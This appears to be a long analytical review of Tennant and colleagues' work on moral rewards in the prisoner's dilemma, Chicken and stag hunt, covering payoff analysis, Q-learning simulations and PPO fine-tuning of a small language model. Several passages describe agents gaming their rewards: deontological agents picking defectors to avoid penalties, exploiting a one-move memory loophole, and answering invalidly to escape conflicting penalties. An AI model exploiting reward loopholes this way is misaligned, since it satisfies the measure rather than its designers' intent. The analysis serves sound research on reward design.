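The utilitarian reward ignores inequality, so it is the same whether two players take turns exploiting each other in the prisoner's dilemma or one exploits the other every time. The total is 4 points a round in both cases. In *Hybrid Approaches*, Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that an agent designed to maximise the collective payoff may do so at the expense of equality. They suggest also measuring how equal the payoffs are and how much the worse-off player gets.

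In the prisoner's dilemma, a utilitarian agent has no reason to exploit its partner, because defecting always lowers the total. In Chicken it does have a reason, as the full table of Tennant and colleagues' payoffs makes clear (the agent's points come first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 (total 4) | 1, 4 (total 5) |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 1 (total 5) | 0, 0 (total 0) |

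In Chicken, a utilitarian agent maximises its one-step reward by defecting if its partner cooperates and cooperating if its partner defects. A selfish agent would make the same choices, because it gets 4 rather than 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 by cooperating with a defector. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the agent's moves which reward it was maximising.

Against a partner who always cooperates, the utilitarian agent defects every round, earning 4 points and leaving the partner with 1. The deontological rule forbids defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, but both criteria can still be satisfied if the partner is willing to take turns defecting. The total is then 5 points every round, and each player averages 2.5, which is more than either gets from mutual cooperation. Neither breaks the deontological rule, because each defects only after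 the other has just defected. However, if they start from mutual cooperation, one of them has to break the rule once to begin the cycle.

#### Adding fairness to the reward

A designer can discourage unequal outcomes by subtracting a multiple of the gap between the players' scores:

total points − λ × difference between the two scores.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets a reward of 4 − 4λ, compared with 2 for defecting, so it should defect if λ is greater than 1/2. In Chicken, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 − 3λ, compared with 4 for cooperating, so it should cooperate if λ is greater than 1/3.

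Setting λ to 1 is enough in both games, and the reward then equals twice the lower of the two scores. *Hybrid Approaches* includes a similar reward among its possible moral rewards, based on the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing what position they will occupy.

This repair has two drawbacks. First, mutual defection becomes stable again in the prisoner's dilemma, as it was under the earlier reward that counted only the worse-off player's points. Second, the agent no longer has a reason to take turns in Chicken. Each turn earns a reward of 5 − 3 = 2, while mutual cooperation earns 4, even though both players would score more points by alternating. Measuring fairness over the whole game would correct this, but the agent would need a record of both players' running totals.

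Mixing fairness with other values can also weaken its protection against exploitation. Tennant and colleagues gave one agent a reward based half on equality and half on cooperating, with each part scored from 0 to 1. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 1 point and the defector gets 4. The mixed reward for cooperating with a defector is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for mutual defection, so the agent kept cooperating and selfish partners exploited it.

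Some evidence suggests that concern for others doesn't have to be a handicap in the long run. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) used simulations and mathematical analysis to study which ways of learning survive evolutionary pressure. They found that selfish learning is unstable in most classical two-player repeated games, and that selection on long-run payoffs favours learners with social preferences. This is a reason to include concern for others in some form, but it doesn't establish what λ should be.

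### Partners who overstate their payoffs

In a matrix game, the training program reads both players' payoffs from a table, so neither can lie about them. Outside one, an agent might have to rely on what its partner reports, and the partner could have a reason to exaggerate.

In Chicken, for example, when a utilitarian agent defects against a cooperator, it gains 2 points and its partner loses 1. If the partner convinces the agent that each of the partner's points is worth three of the agent's, the loss counts as 3, and the agent should cooperate instead. The agent already cooperates with defectors, so it now cooperates whatever the partner does, and the partner can take 4 points every round by defecting. Any exaggeration by a factor of more than 2 has this effect.

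In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner gains nothing by exaggerating how much it benefits from the agent's help, because an honest partner already receives unconditional cooperation. But if the agent lost 1 point by helping and the partner gained only half a point, helping would reduce the total. A partner who claimed to gain 3 points would still get the help.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a related objection to utilitarianism with his "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Maximising total well-being would mean sacrificing everyone else to it. Nozick's objection is to the theory itself, because the monster's gains are real. A dishonest partner exploits the way the agent measures payoffs, so even a utilitarian who accepted the monster's claim could want to check the partner's.

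Putting every player's reported payoffs on the same scale, say from 0 to 4, would prevent a partner from multiplying them. It would also hide real differences, so a partner with a lot at stake would count no more than one with almost nothing to lose. And the partner could still lie within the scale. In Chicken, it could claim to get 4 points from mutual cooperation and 0 when the agent defects against it. The agent would then calculate a total of 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so it would cooperate.

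The deontological reward avoids this problem, because it doesn't use the partner's payoffs at all.

### Mutual defection with a perfect score

When two deontological agents defect in every round, neither ever faces a partner who has just cooperated, so each receives a moral reward of 0. This is the maximum, and they would receive the same for constant cooperation. But they earn only 1 point each per round, when mutual cooperation would give them 3. Tennant and colleagues recognise that this reward makes defecting against a defector "just as valid" as cooperating with a cooperator.

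Whether this is a failure depends on why the designer chose the rule. It is not a failure if the rule was meant only to prevent betrayal, but it is if the rule was meant to support cooperation through reciprocity, because the agents get a perfect score without cooperating. The moral reward alone would not reveal the lack of cooperation, so researchers also need to count how often the agents cooperate.

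The rule can also keep agents cooperating when defecting would be better for both, because it applies to the move called "cooperate" whether or not that move helps anyone. In another of Tennant and colleagues' games, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate, 4 if both defect and 0 if their moves differ. After a round of mutual cooperation, two deontological agents have to keep cooperating to avoid the penalty, so they each keep earning 1 point instead of 4.

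An agent that can choose its partners can also keep a clean record by avoiding cooperators. Suppose it moves at random in 5 percent of rounds and therefore defects by accident in 2.5 percent. If the penalty for betraying a cooperator is 5, the agent's average penalty per round is 0.125 with a steady cooperator and zero with a permanent defector. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) used these settings, and its deontological agents learned to choose defectors, who then exploited them.

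#### A duty to forgive

Rewarding every cooperative move would remove the perfect score for mutual defection, but it would also produce an unconditional cooperator. A compromise is for the agent to always cooperate after its partner cooperates, and to cooperate with some probability *p* after its partner defects. If the partner reciprocates, this will eventually restore mutual cooperation.

How much the agent loses to a partner that always defects depends on *p*. The agent averages 1 − *p* points a round and the partner averages 1 + 3*p*. If *p* is 1/3, the agent gets two thirds of a point and the partner gets 2, which is less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. If *p* is greater than 2/3, the partner averages more than 3 points by always defecting, so a selfish partner has no reason to cooperate.

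Partial forgiveness is also difficult to teach through a reward. After a defection, a one-step learner on the blended reward loses 1 point by cooperating. A bonus of more than 1 for forgiving would make it forgive every time, and a smaller bonus would not change its best policy. To get partial forgiveness, the designer would have to give the agent extra information, such as a random signal or a count of the partner's recent defections.

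### The limits of a one-move memory

The deontological penalty depends on the partner's previous move, while the agent's points depend on the partner's current move. If a partner who defected last round returns to cooperation, the agent can defect in that round, gain 4 points and incur no penalty. Tit-for-tat, the best one-step policy under the blended reward, always defects in this situation.

The problem is clearest with a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting. Suppose the partner defected just before round 1 and the agent plays tit-for-tat:

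| Round | Partner | Agent | Points (agent, partner) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 4, 0 | None |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 0, 4 | None |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 4, 0 | None |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 0, 4 | None |

The agent never breaks the rule, yet it defects every time the partner cooperates. At first this could be an innocent mistake, because the players move simultaneously and the agent doesn't know that its partner has switched to cooperating. But the agent could learn that this partner always cooperates after defecting, and exploit this pattern without penalty.

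A partner's accidental defection also permits the agent to defect, so after one mistake two tit-for-tat players can take turns defecting without a penalty for any of the retaliation.

One repair is to wait until both players have moved and then penalise the agent if it defected while its partner cooperated. Under the blended reward, defecting then earns 1 whatever the partner does, because the penalty of 3 reduces the payoff for exploiting a cooperator to 1. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* on average, so the agent should cooperate when *q* is greater than 1/3.

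This closes the loophole, but it penalises an agent for something it may not have been able to know. It also makes the purely deontological agent easier to exploit, because defecting now risks a penalty whenever the partner might cooperate. Cooperating never risks one, so the safest policy is to cooperate regardless of the partner's record.

A rule with longer memory can allow for accidents. For instance, it could permit the agent to defect only if its partner defected in both of the last two rounds, so that a single mistake would not justify retaliation. But a selfish partner could then defect every other round without ever giving the agent permission to retaliate. The partner would alternate between 4 and 3 points, averaging 3.5, while the agent would average 1.5. Because steady cooperation earns the partner only 3 points per round, it would gain by defecting regularly under this rule.

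More memory also makes training harder. Two players can produce four combinations of moves in one round, 16 in two and 64 in three, so the agent sees fewer examples of each situation for the same amount of training. Tennant and colleagues leave longer histories to future work.

### Refusing to choose

A language model can also avoid breaking the rule by giving an answer that isn't a valid move. Tennant and colleagues' program penalizes an invalid answer by 6, more than any valid move. Under the deontological reward, even a much smaller penalty would deter this, because cooperating carries no penalty. But the penalty is the only deterrent, because the program doesn't pass the invalid answer on to the partner, who therefore can't respond to it.

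An agent would get more reward by refusing to give a valid answer if every valid move earned less than −6. This could happen by accident if a designer wrote the payoffs as losses, as in the original story about prison sentences. Subtracting 10 from every payoff keeps the dilemma the same but changes the combined payoff for mutual cooperation from 6 to −14. Every other total is even lower, so a utilitarian agent would do best by never giving a valid answer.

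Conflicting duties could have the same effect. If one rule penalised defecting, another penalised cooperating and both penalties were above 6, an invalid answer would carry the smallest penalty. In *Hybrid Approaches*, Tennant and colleagues describe a robot in an Isaac Asimov story that leaves its human colleagues in danger by standing still, because moving in either direction might break one of its laws. They also cite experiments in which "ethical" robots reached a similar deadlock.

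A larger penalty for invalid answers would remove the incentive to give them. Tennant and colleagues tried penalties of 15 and 100 before settling on 6. But when both actions would seriously harm someone, refusing may be the right response, and a penalty large enough to prevent evasion would also discourage refusing.

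## Simulations with simple learning agents

Before Tennant and colleagues trained a language model on moral rewards, they tested such rewards on much simpler learning agents in two simulation studies. The first paired agents with different rewards, and they learned by playing each other. The second let each of 16 agents in a population choose whom to play. Neither study tested a reward that combines an agent's own points with a moral term, so the results apply only to utilitarian and deontological rewards used on their own.

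### How the agents learn

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* (2023), the agents use tabular Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each agent keeps a table with one entry for each move in each situation. A situation is the pair of moves the two players made in the previous round, so there are four situations and eight entries. Each entry, *Q*, estimates the total reward that will follow from making that move. After every round, the agent updates the entry for the move it has just made:

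new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (reward + γ × best *Q* in the next situation − old *Q*).

The learning rate α, set at 0.01, controls how far one round shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ has the same role as δ in the payoff analysis. Tennant and colleagues set it at 0.9, so the estimate includes future rewards as well as the immediate one.

All entries start at zero, and at first the agents move at random. The share of random moves falls steadily to zero over 10,000 rounds, and the agents increasingly choose the move with the higher entry. Tennant and colleagues repeated each pairing 100 times from different random starts and recorded the agents' moves at the end.

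Six types of agent make 21 possible pairings, and the researchers ran all of them in three games, for a total of 6,300 runs. That many runs would take a lot of compute with a language model, which has to process a prompt for every move. Researchers can also inspect what an agent has learned, because its whole policy is in a table of eight numbers.

The drawback is that an agent whose table starts as eight zeros has no knowledge, language or habit of cooperating, and "cooperate" is only a column label in that table. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about cooperation and betrayal before its first round, and may already favour one of the moves. The simulations can therefore show what behaviour a reward produces from scratch, but not how easily it changes a model that already has tendencies.

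### Three games and three virtues

The three games were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken (which the paper calls the Volunteer's Dilemma) and the stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can settle for a hare alone. The payoffs were as follows, with the agent's points first:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
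| **Only the agent cooperates** | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Only the agent defects** | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Both defect** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Tennant and colleagues describe the games in terms of greed and fear. Greed is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and fear is the risk of cooperating with a defector. The prisoner's dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear.

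This prisoner's dilemma differs slightly from the one the language model later played. Cooperating still lowers the agent's score by 1 point, but it raises the partner's by 2 points instead of 3. Cooperating therefore raises the utilitarian reward by 1 point a round instead of 2.

A selfish agent learned from its own points. The utilitarian and deontological agents used the two familiar formulas, with a penalty of 5 for betrayal. Tennant and colleagues also drew on virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that judges people by traits of character such as fairness and generosity. They defined three rewards:

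- The equality reward is 1 − (difference between the two scores ÷ total score), which is 1 when the players earn the same.
- The kindness reward is 5 for cooperating, whatever the partner does, and 0 for defecting.
- The mixed reward is the half-equality, half-kindness combination from the earlier discussion of fairness.

These rewards may have little to do with virtue. The equality reward depends on outcomes, like the utilitarian one, and the kindness reward follows a rule about the agent's own move. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge this in their classification, which separates virtues from the other theories by whether a value comes from within the agent or from society. But a Q-learning agent receives a number either way, so the source of the value doesn't affect what it learns.

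*Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) comes closer to the traditional idea, because its agents have traits such as courage and generosity that can change during the simulation. In populations of 100, agents that learned from praise and blame did only marginally better than agents that did not learn.

### Who exploits whom

In the prisoner's dilemma, four of the five moral types behaved identically. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents never defected against anyone at the end of training, so the table groups them as "cooperative":

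| | Selfish partner | Cooperative partner | Equality partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agent** | Mutual defection | Agent exploits partner | Mutual defection |
| **Cooperative agent** | Partner exploits agent | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation, except that the partner exploits the agent in 15–20% of runs |
| **Equality agent** | Mutual defection | Mutual cooperation, except that the agent exploits the partner in 15–20% of runs | Mutual defection in half the runs |

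Every cooperative agent paired with a selfish one ended up earning 1 point a round while its partner earned 4. Only the equality agent protected itself, and in doing so it gave up cooperation with other equality agents.

How bad this is depends on the measure. Tennant and colleagues used three: the players' combined points, the equality of their scores, and the points of whoever earned less. For a single round of this game, the payoffs give:

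| | Combined points | Equality | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual cooperation** | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| **One player exploits the other** | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Mutual defection** | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation is best or equal best on every measure, and any pairing of the four cooperative types achieved it. When a moral agent's partner is selfish, accepting exploitation scores better than defecting on combined points but worse on the other two measures. A designer who reported only combined points would therefore count the exploited utilitarian as a partial success. Equality alone would also be misleading, because mutual defection gets full marks on it.

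#### Why the deontological agents cooperated

Two deontological learners ended in mutual cooperation in all 100 runs, even though two such agents can defect in every round without a penalty. This is probably because mutual defection isn't stable. If both agents choose at random after a defection, they will soon happen to cooperate in the same round. From then on, each has just seen the other cooperate, so defecting would bring a penalty, and they keep cooperating.

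Nothing similar happens against a partner who always defects. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas*, which includes tests against fixed strategies, the deontological agent defected against such a partner in half the runs, as random choice would produce. The utilitarian, kind and mixed agents always let the partner exploit them.

It is harder to explain why a selfish learner, which also ends up defecting constantly, exploited the deontological agent in every run instead of half. The values in the agent's table don't account for the difference. Cooperating always earns 0, so the best value available in any situation is 0, and the entries for both moves after a defection stay at 0 throughout training. The agent's choice then depends on how the program breaks ties. The 100 percent figure may therefore reflect a detail of the program, so it is weak evidence that the rule itself leads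 to unconditional cooperation. The same figure is solid evidence for the utilitarian agent, whose reward is higher for cooperating whatever the partner does.

#### Why the equality agents were slow

The equality agent occasionally exploited cooperative partners because it had not finished learning. When Tennant and colleagues extended training from 10,000 rounds to 50,000, it learned to cooperate with them in every run. In the shorter experiment, it had produced less equality than agents whose rewards were not based on equality.

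The formula suggests why learning took so long. Early in training the partner moves at random, cooperating half the time. Cooperating earns the agent an equality reward of 1 if the partner cooperates and 0.4 if it defects, and defecting earns the reverse, so both moves average 0.7. The agent can't learn to prefer either move until its partner's behaviour becomes more predictable.

This may also explain a result for the mixed agent. A one-step calculation shows that it should defect against a constant defector when equality makes up more than 62.5 percent of its reward. In the simulations, a selfish partner still exploited it at weights up to 80 percent. While the partner was still moving at random, both moves earned the same equality reward on average, so even a small weight on kindness was enough to teach the agent to cooperate.

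#### How much exploration matters

Tennant and colleagues also tested agents that explored very little, making 5 percent of their moves at random throughout, with each agent playing against another of the same type. Deontological and kind agents still learned mutual cooperation. The utilitarian agents did not learn a consistent policy and ended in each of the four possible outcomes about a quarter of the time.

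The researchers found that early experience had locked these agents into a poor policy, partly because their tables of move values started at zero. Every utilitarian reward in this game is between 4 and 6, so the first move an agent tries gets a positive value. That value is higher than the untried move's zero, so the agent tends to repeat the first move. A betrayal penalty pushes a move's value below zero, so the agent tends to try the other move instead. This fits the earlier observation that the utilitarian reward is harder to learn from, although high starting values would probably have reduced the problem.

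#### Selfish agents that missed their best policy

The selfish agent's results agree less well with the payoff analysis. Against a fixed tit-for-tat partner in the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect in every run. With these payoffs, cooperating loses the agent 1 point now and gains it 2 points in the next round, so a selfish learner should cooperate if it weights the next round more than half as much as the present one. This agent's weight was 0.9. If tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, steady cooperation earns 30 discounted points, compared with 22 for constant defection.

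The selfish agent's policy, which Tennant and colleagues call "safe", was not the best available. One possible explanation is that the agent had not finished learning, as may also be true of the equality agent.

The selfish agent also did not always make its best move in the other two games. In Chicken, defecting against a partner who always cooperates earns 5 points instead of 4, but the agent defected against the cooperative moral agents in only about 57 percent of runs and cooperated with them in most of the rest. In the stag hunt, cooperating with a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 4, but the agent defected in up to 43 percent of runs.

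In both Chicken and the stag hunt, cooperating and defecting each earn 3 points on average against a partner who moves at random, so a selfish agent learns almost nothing early on about which is better. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against such a partner earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. When the partner was a fixed program that always cooperated, the selfish agent exploited it in Chicken and cooperated with it in the stag hunt, the choice that earns more points in each game. The mixed results against learning partners therefore probably arise because the partner is still experimenting while the agent learns. They aren't good evidence that selfish agents become more considerate in Chicken.

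The cooperative moral agents never exploited anyone in any of the three games. For the utilitarian agent, this result depends on the payoffs used for Chicken. In these simulations, mutual cooperation gives a total of 8 points and exploitation gives 7, but with the Chicken payoffs in the earlier analysis, exploitation gives the higher total.

### Populations that choose their partners

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* studied agents that choose their partners instead of playing in fixed pairs. In each episode, each of 16 agents picked a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues later gave the language model. They ran each population 20 times, for 30,000 episodes each time.

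An agent choosing a partner sees the last move of each of the other 15 agents. It then decides how to play based only on its chosen partner's last move. There are too many combinations of 15 moves for a table, so each agent has two small neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing. The discount factor is 0.99, so the agents have reason to consider how a move will affect later rounds.

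The simulations use nine types of agent: one selfish, four that the researchers call pro-social (utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness), and four anti-social opposites. The anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the combined points, the malicious deontological agent earns a reward for betrayal, and the
other two earn rewards for inequality and for defecting, respectively. Each population contains eight agents of one type and one of each of the others.

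#### What each majority does to cooperation

Populations with a utilitarian or a kind majority cooperated most, at around 70 percent by the end. In both, 11 of the 16 agents are pro-social, so the rate would be about 69 percent if all of those cooperated and everyone else defected. The majority raised cooperation mainly by cooperating itself, and there is little sign that it led the other agents to cooperate.

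A population with a deontological majority cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, even though the deontological agents learned to cooperate almost always, and did so sooner than any other type. The overall rate was lower because the deontological agents mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, to avoid penalties for accidental betrayals. Those partners therefore played more often, and they defected each time.

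Deontological agents earned fewer points than any other type, though their moral reward stayed high. The anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents did especially well alongside them. No agent in the population punished these exploiters, and their victims kept returning to them. Tennant and colleagues call the deontological agents' behaviour "self-sabotaging" and warn that a narrowly defined norm could harm a whole population.

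The researchers could probably have prevented this without changing the norm. The program trained both networks on the same moral reward, so an agent chose partners solely to avoid penalties. They could instead have trained the partner-choosing network on the agent's own points and kept the betrayal penalty for the network that plays. The agent would then have a reason to look for cooperators and would still learn not to betray them, though accidental betrayals would become more common. The researchers did not test this change.

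An equality majority cooperated less than any other pro-social majority. Its agents reached equal scores through mutual defection about as often as through mutual cooperation, as the reward formula allows. The population with an anti-utilitarian majority cooperated least, because mutual defection gives the lowest combined score.

The speed of learning partly matched the payoff analysis. The deontological agents settled within about the first thousand episodes, while cooperation in the utilitarian population did not become stable until about episode 13,000. The kindness reward should be the easiest to learn, since cooperating always earns it. But the kind agents went through a long period of increasing defection, which an analysis of a single pair of players would not have predicted. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to partner selection, because defecting for a while made an agent more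 likely to be chosen.

#### How selfish agents fare and change

Selfish agents generally earned more points than pro-social ones, and in most populations they defected nearly all the time. Even among eight utilitarians, a selfish agent's cooperation rate fell to about 10 percent by the second half of training. The payoffs make this expected, since unconditional cooperators never retaliate, however many there are.

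The exception was the population with an equality majority, where the selfish agent cooperated nearly 40 percent of the time. Tennant and colleagues note that the equality agents cooperated at about the same rate, and infer that this led the selfish agent to do the same. A partner's rate of cooperation alone doesn't explain this, because defecting earns 1 more point in any single round whatever the partner does. A better explanation may be that equality agents reciprocate. They do best by matching the move they expect from their partner, and they can predict it only from the partner's last move. A selfish agent that has just cooperated is therefore more likely to meet cooperation in the next round, much as it would against tit-for-tat.

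If that is right, the agents that did most to improve the behaviour of selfish agents were conditional cooperators, which also cooperated least reliably among themselves. But each of these populations contained only one selfish agent, so the finding is based on 20 agents in total.

Partner selection can produce cooperation without any moral rewards. Tennant and colleagues cite earlier research in which purely selfish agents learned to cooperate because other agents preferred cooperators as partners. In their own mixed populations, the incentive to cooperate was weaker. Some agents preferred to play with defectors, and selfish agents remained about as popular as most other types even when they were the majority.

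A population's mix of learning speeds may matter as well as its mix of values. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) finds that even when all learners are selfish and short-sighted, they can avoid settling on constant defection if some learn faster than others. Randomness in the learning process can have a similar effect. Tennant and colleagues gave all their agents the same learning rate, so their selfish agents might have cooperated more in a population with varied rates. However, their agents did learn from small, noisy samples of play, and the selfish ones still defected.

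## The main experiment with a language model

Unlike the simulated agents, a language model has already learned tendencies from a large amount of text before it plays the game. Tennant and colleagues tested whether training with moral rewards could still get such a model to play as intended.

### Set-up

The researchers used Gemma-2-2b-it, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters that had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. It was small even by 2024 standards. They wanted their findings to apply to agents in everyday use, many of which are likely to run on models small enough for individual devices.

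Each training run had 1,000 episodes. The program began each episode by writing a randomly chosen previous round into the prompt, as if the players had already met. The model then played five rounds against tit-for-tat, and each prompt showed the moves from the round before. After the five rounds, PPO updated the model once using its five answers. A full run had 5,000 rounds, half as many as in the first simulation study. Tennant and colleagues had suggested that a language model's general knowledge might let it learn with less trial and error than an agent trained from scratch. The smaller number fits that idea, but the two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly.

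The researchers chose a batch of five rounds as a compromise between stable training and the memory of a single graphics processor. With a batch this small, one unusual round makes up a fifth of the evidence for an update. To save more memory, they stored the original weights in a compressed 4-bit form and trained only low-rank adapters. The adapters' rank, which controls how complex a change they can make to the model, was 64.

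The four rewards were the ones in the payoff analysis, with a penalty of 3 for betrayal and 6 for an invalid answer. "Action1" meant cooperate and "action2" meant defect. The model's tokenizer splits each of these words into two tokens, so the program cut off every answer after two tokens. An answer that began "I would choose" was therefore invalid. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds and reported the averages.

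Every prompt asked which action the model would take to get the highest possible score, even when the reward was moral. Because the wording was the same throughout, any difference between the trained models must come from the rewards. The moral models also could not have cooperated simply because the prompt asked them to.

However, the moral rewards sometimes trained the model to act against the prompt's request for a high score. In slides for the conference presentation, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) list as an assumption that an agent receives its goal through both prompting and fine-tuning. In a single round of this game, the prompt favours defection and the utilitarian reward favours cooperation. A model trained this way might learn either to value the partner's points or that requests for a high score don't mean what they appear to mean. A neutral question, such as which action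 the model would take, would have avoided this ambiguity.

### Four rewards against tit-for-tat

The model learned a different way of playing from each reward, and all four results match the best policies for a one-step learner:

| Reward | Behaviour after training | Best one-step policy |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Defects nearly 100% of the time | Always defect |
| Deontological | Almost never betrays, and mostly cooperates | Cooperate after cooperation; either move after defection |
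| Utilitarian | Reaches mutual cooperation, but learns more slowly | Always cooperate |
| Blended | Avoids betrayal, and cooperates about half the time | Tit-for-tat |

The experiment is good evidence that PPO can teach a small language model to maximise rewards of this kind. It is weaker evidence about morality, because the training program would have worked the same way if the formulas had rewarded something pointless.

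#### More cooperation than the rule requires

The model trained on the deontological reward soon almost entirely stopped betraying its partner. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, though the reward is 0 for either move after the partner defects. Tennant and colleagues note that the rule did not directly encourage this, but don't explain why it happened.

Training on responses to cooperation probably carried over to the nearly identical prompts where the partner had defected, and no penalty corrected it.

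Playing against tit-for-tat would strengthen the habit. A model that always cooperates with this partner sees a cooperative previous move in four of every five rounds on average, because only the random starting moves can be defections. It therefore gets little practice in responding to defection. The reward does not maintain the extra cooperation, so a designer could not count on that cooperation with another model or partner.

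#### Slower learning from the utilitarian reward

The utilitarian model learned to cooperate steadily with tit-for-tat, but Tennant and colleagues observed that it took longer to settle than the deontological model. The simulations showed the same difference. Judging from the payoff analysis, one cause may be that the partner's move changes the utilitarian reward as much as the model's own move does.

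The penalty for invalid answers may also have contributed. If the partner cooperates half the time, the average utilitarian reward is 5 for cooperating, 3 for defecting and −6 for an invalid answer. The gap between valid and invalid answers averages 10, five times the gap between the two moves. Under the deontological reward, after the partner has cooperated, the corresponding gaps are 4.5 and 3. While invalid answers are still common, the utilitarian reward therefore mainly teaches the model to answer in the right format, and teaches it less about which move to choose than the deontological reward does.

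This can't be the whole explanation. Under the game reward, the gap between valid and invalid answers is eight times the gap between the moves, so the selfish model should have been the slowest of the three. But the researchers describe only the utilitarian policy as slow.

#### Why the blended model cooperated half the time

In the published paper, Tennant and colleagues report that the blended model learned to cooperate or defect "with equal probability across the five runs" while avoiding betrayal. Their slides reproduce an earlier draft of the passage, which describes this as a "50%-50% Cooperate-Defect strategy". The model avoided defecting after its partner had cooperated, so it was not choosing with even odds every round, though both descriptions could give that impression.

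The model had most likely learned to play tit-for-tat. The researchers do not say this, but it follows from their two findings and the training set-up. A model that never betrays its partner can defect only after the partner has defected. The partner here played tit-for-tat, so it defected only if the model had defected in the previous round or if the random starting moves included a defection. If all starting moves are equally likely, a model that never betrays this partner can defect in at most half of its rounds on average, and it reaches half only by answering every defection with a defection.

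If the model had been even slightly forgiving, cooperating after one in five defections, its overall cooperation rate would have been noticeably different, at about two thirds.

By the same argument, a run with far more defection than cooperation would have to include betrayals. If betrayals were rare in all five runs and the average cooperation rate was one half, the rate in each run must have been close to one half. That would rule out reading "across the five runs" to mean that the model mostly cooperated in some runs and mostly defected in others.

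Tennant and colleagues conclude that the blended model keeps to its norm "even as they work to obtain high payoffs on the game itself". It does keep to the norm, but its payoffs were not high. When tit-for-tat plays against itself from random starts, it earns an average of 2 points a round. Constant cooperation would have earned 2.7 points a round in the same five-round episodes, without any penalty.

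### Is constant defection an equilibrium?

Tennant and colleagues call the selfish model's constant defection a "classic Nash Equilibrium" against tit-for-tat, but the payoff analysis showed that this is true only if rewards in the next round count for little. We can calculate how much reward the model lost by always defecting from the length of the training episodes.

Suppose the previous moves are random and the model's total for the episode is what counts. Against tit-for-tat, its average total over five rounds would be:

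| Policy | Points over five rounds |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 6.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 |
| Always cooperate | 13.5 |

Constant cooperation earns more than twice as much as constant defection. Defecting only in the last round would earn 14.5, but the model sees only the previous round, so it can't time a final defection. Of all the fixed rules based only on the previous round, constant cooperation earns the most.

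Constant defection is therefore not an equilibrium against tit-for-tat over a five-round episode. The selfish model behaved as if each round were the last.

The reason is the training software. Tennant and colleagues used TRL, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. In the version they used, the standard PPO trainer takes a list of prompts, answers and scores, and treats each answer as a complete episode. It can share credit between the two tokens of an answer, but it can't pass credit from one round to an earlier one. The five rounds go into the same update, but each has its own score.

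The researchers could have got around this by adding later points to an earlier round's score before giving it to the trainer, but their reward formulas use only the current round's payoffs and moves and the partner's move in the previous round. A longer horizon would probably also have produced different behaviour, since both the selfish and the blended model settled on policies that earned less over five rounds than steady cooperation would have. This evidence strongly suggests that the model was a one-step learner.

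The game reward alone might have produced cooperation against tit-for-tat if the model had also received credit for the points it earned in the next round. Testing this would have separated the effect of the moral rewards from the effect of short-sighted training.

### Other training partners

#### A second learning model

In a second set of runs, the partner was another language model being trained at the same time. Such a partner is harder to learn from than tit-for-tat because its behaviour keeps changing. Tennant and colleagues found similar results for the game and deontological rewards, but the utilitarian and blended models defected slightly more.

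A changing partner could explain both increases. The utilitarian reward depends on the partner's current move, so the benefit of cooperating is harder to learn when the partner's behavior keeps shifting. The blended reward makes defection the best reply to a defection, and a partner model early in its training may often defect unprovoked, which tit-for-tat never does.

However, the comparison is flawed because the batch size also changed. Training two models uses more memory, so the researchers reduced the batch from five rounds to three. Each model therefore played 3,000 rounds over the same 1,000 episodes, 40 percent fewer than against tit-for-tat, and each update used fewer rounds. The utilitarian model already learned slowly, so it might have defected more simply because it had less practice. Running the tit-for-tat experiment with batches of three would have shown how much of the difference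 came from the partner.

#### Partners with simpler rules

Tennant and colleagues also trained the model with each reward against partners that moved at random, always cooperated or always defected. They plotted the moves during training but did not discuss the results in the text. The rewards do make definite predictions for these partners, assuming five-round episodes and random previous moves. The table gives the share of rounds in which the best one-step policy cooperates:

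| Partner | Game | Utilitarian | Deontological | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 100% | 50–100% | 50% |
| Random | 0% | 100% | 50–100% | 50% |
| Always cooperates | 0% | 100% | 90–100% | 90% |
| Always defects | 0% | 100% | 10–100% | 10% |

These figures are calculated, not measured. An overall cooperation rate describes a policy poorly, because the blended model would follow the same rule in all four cases while its cooperation rate ranged from 10 to 90 percent.

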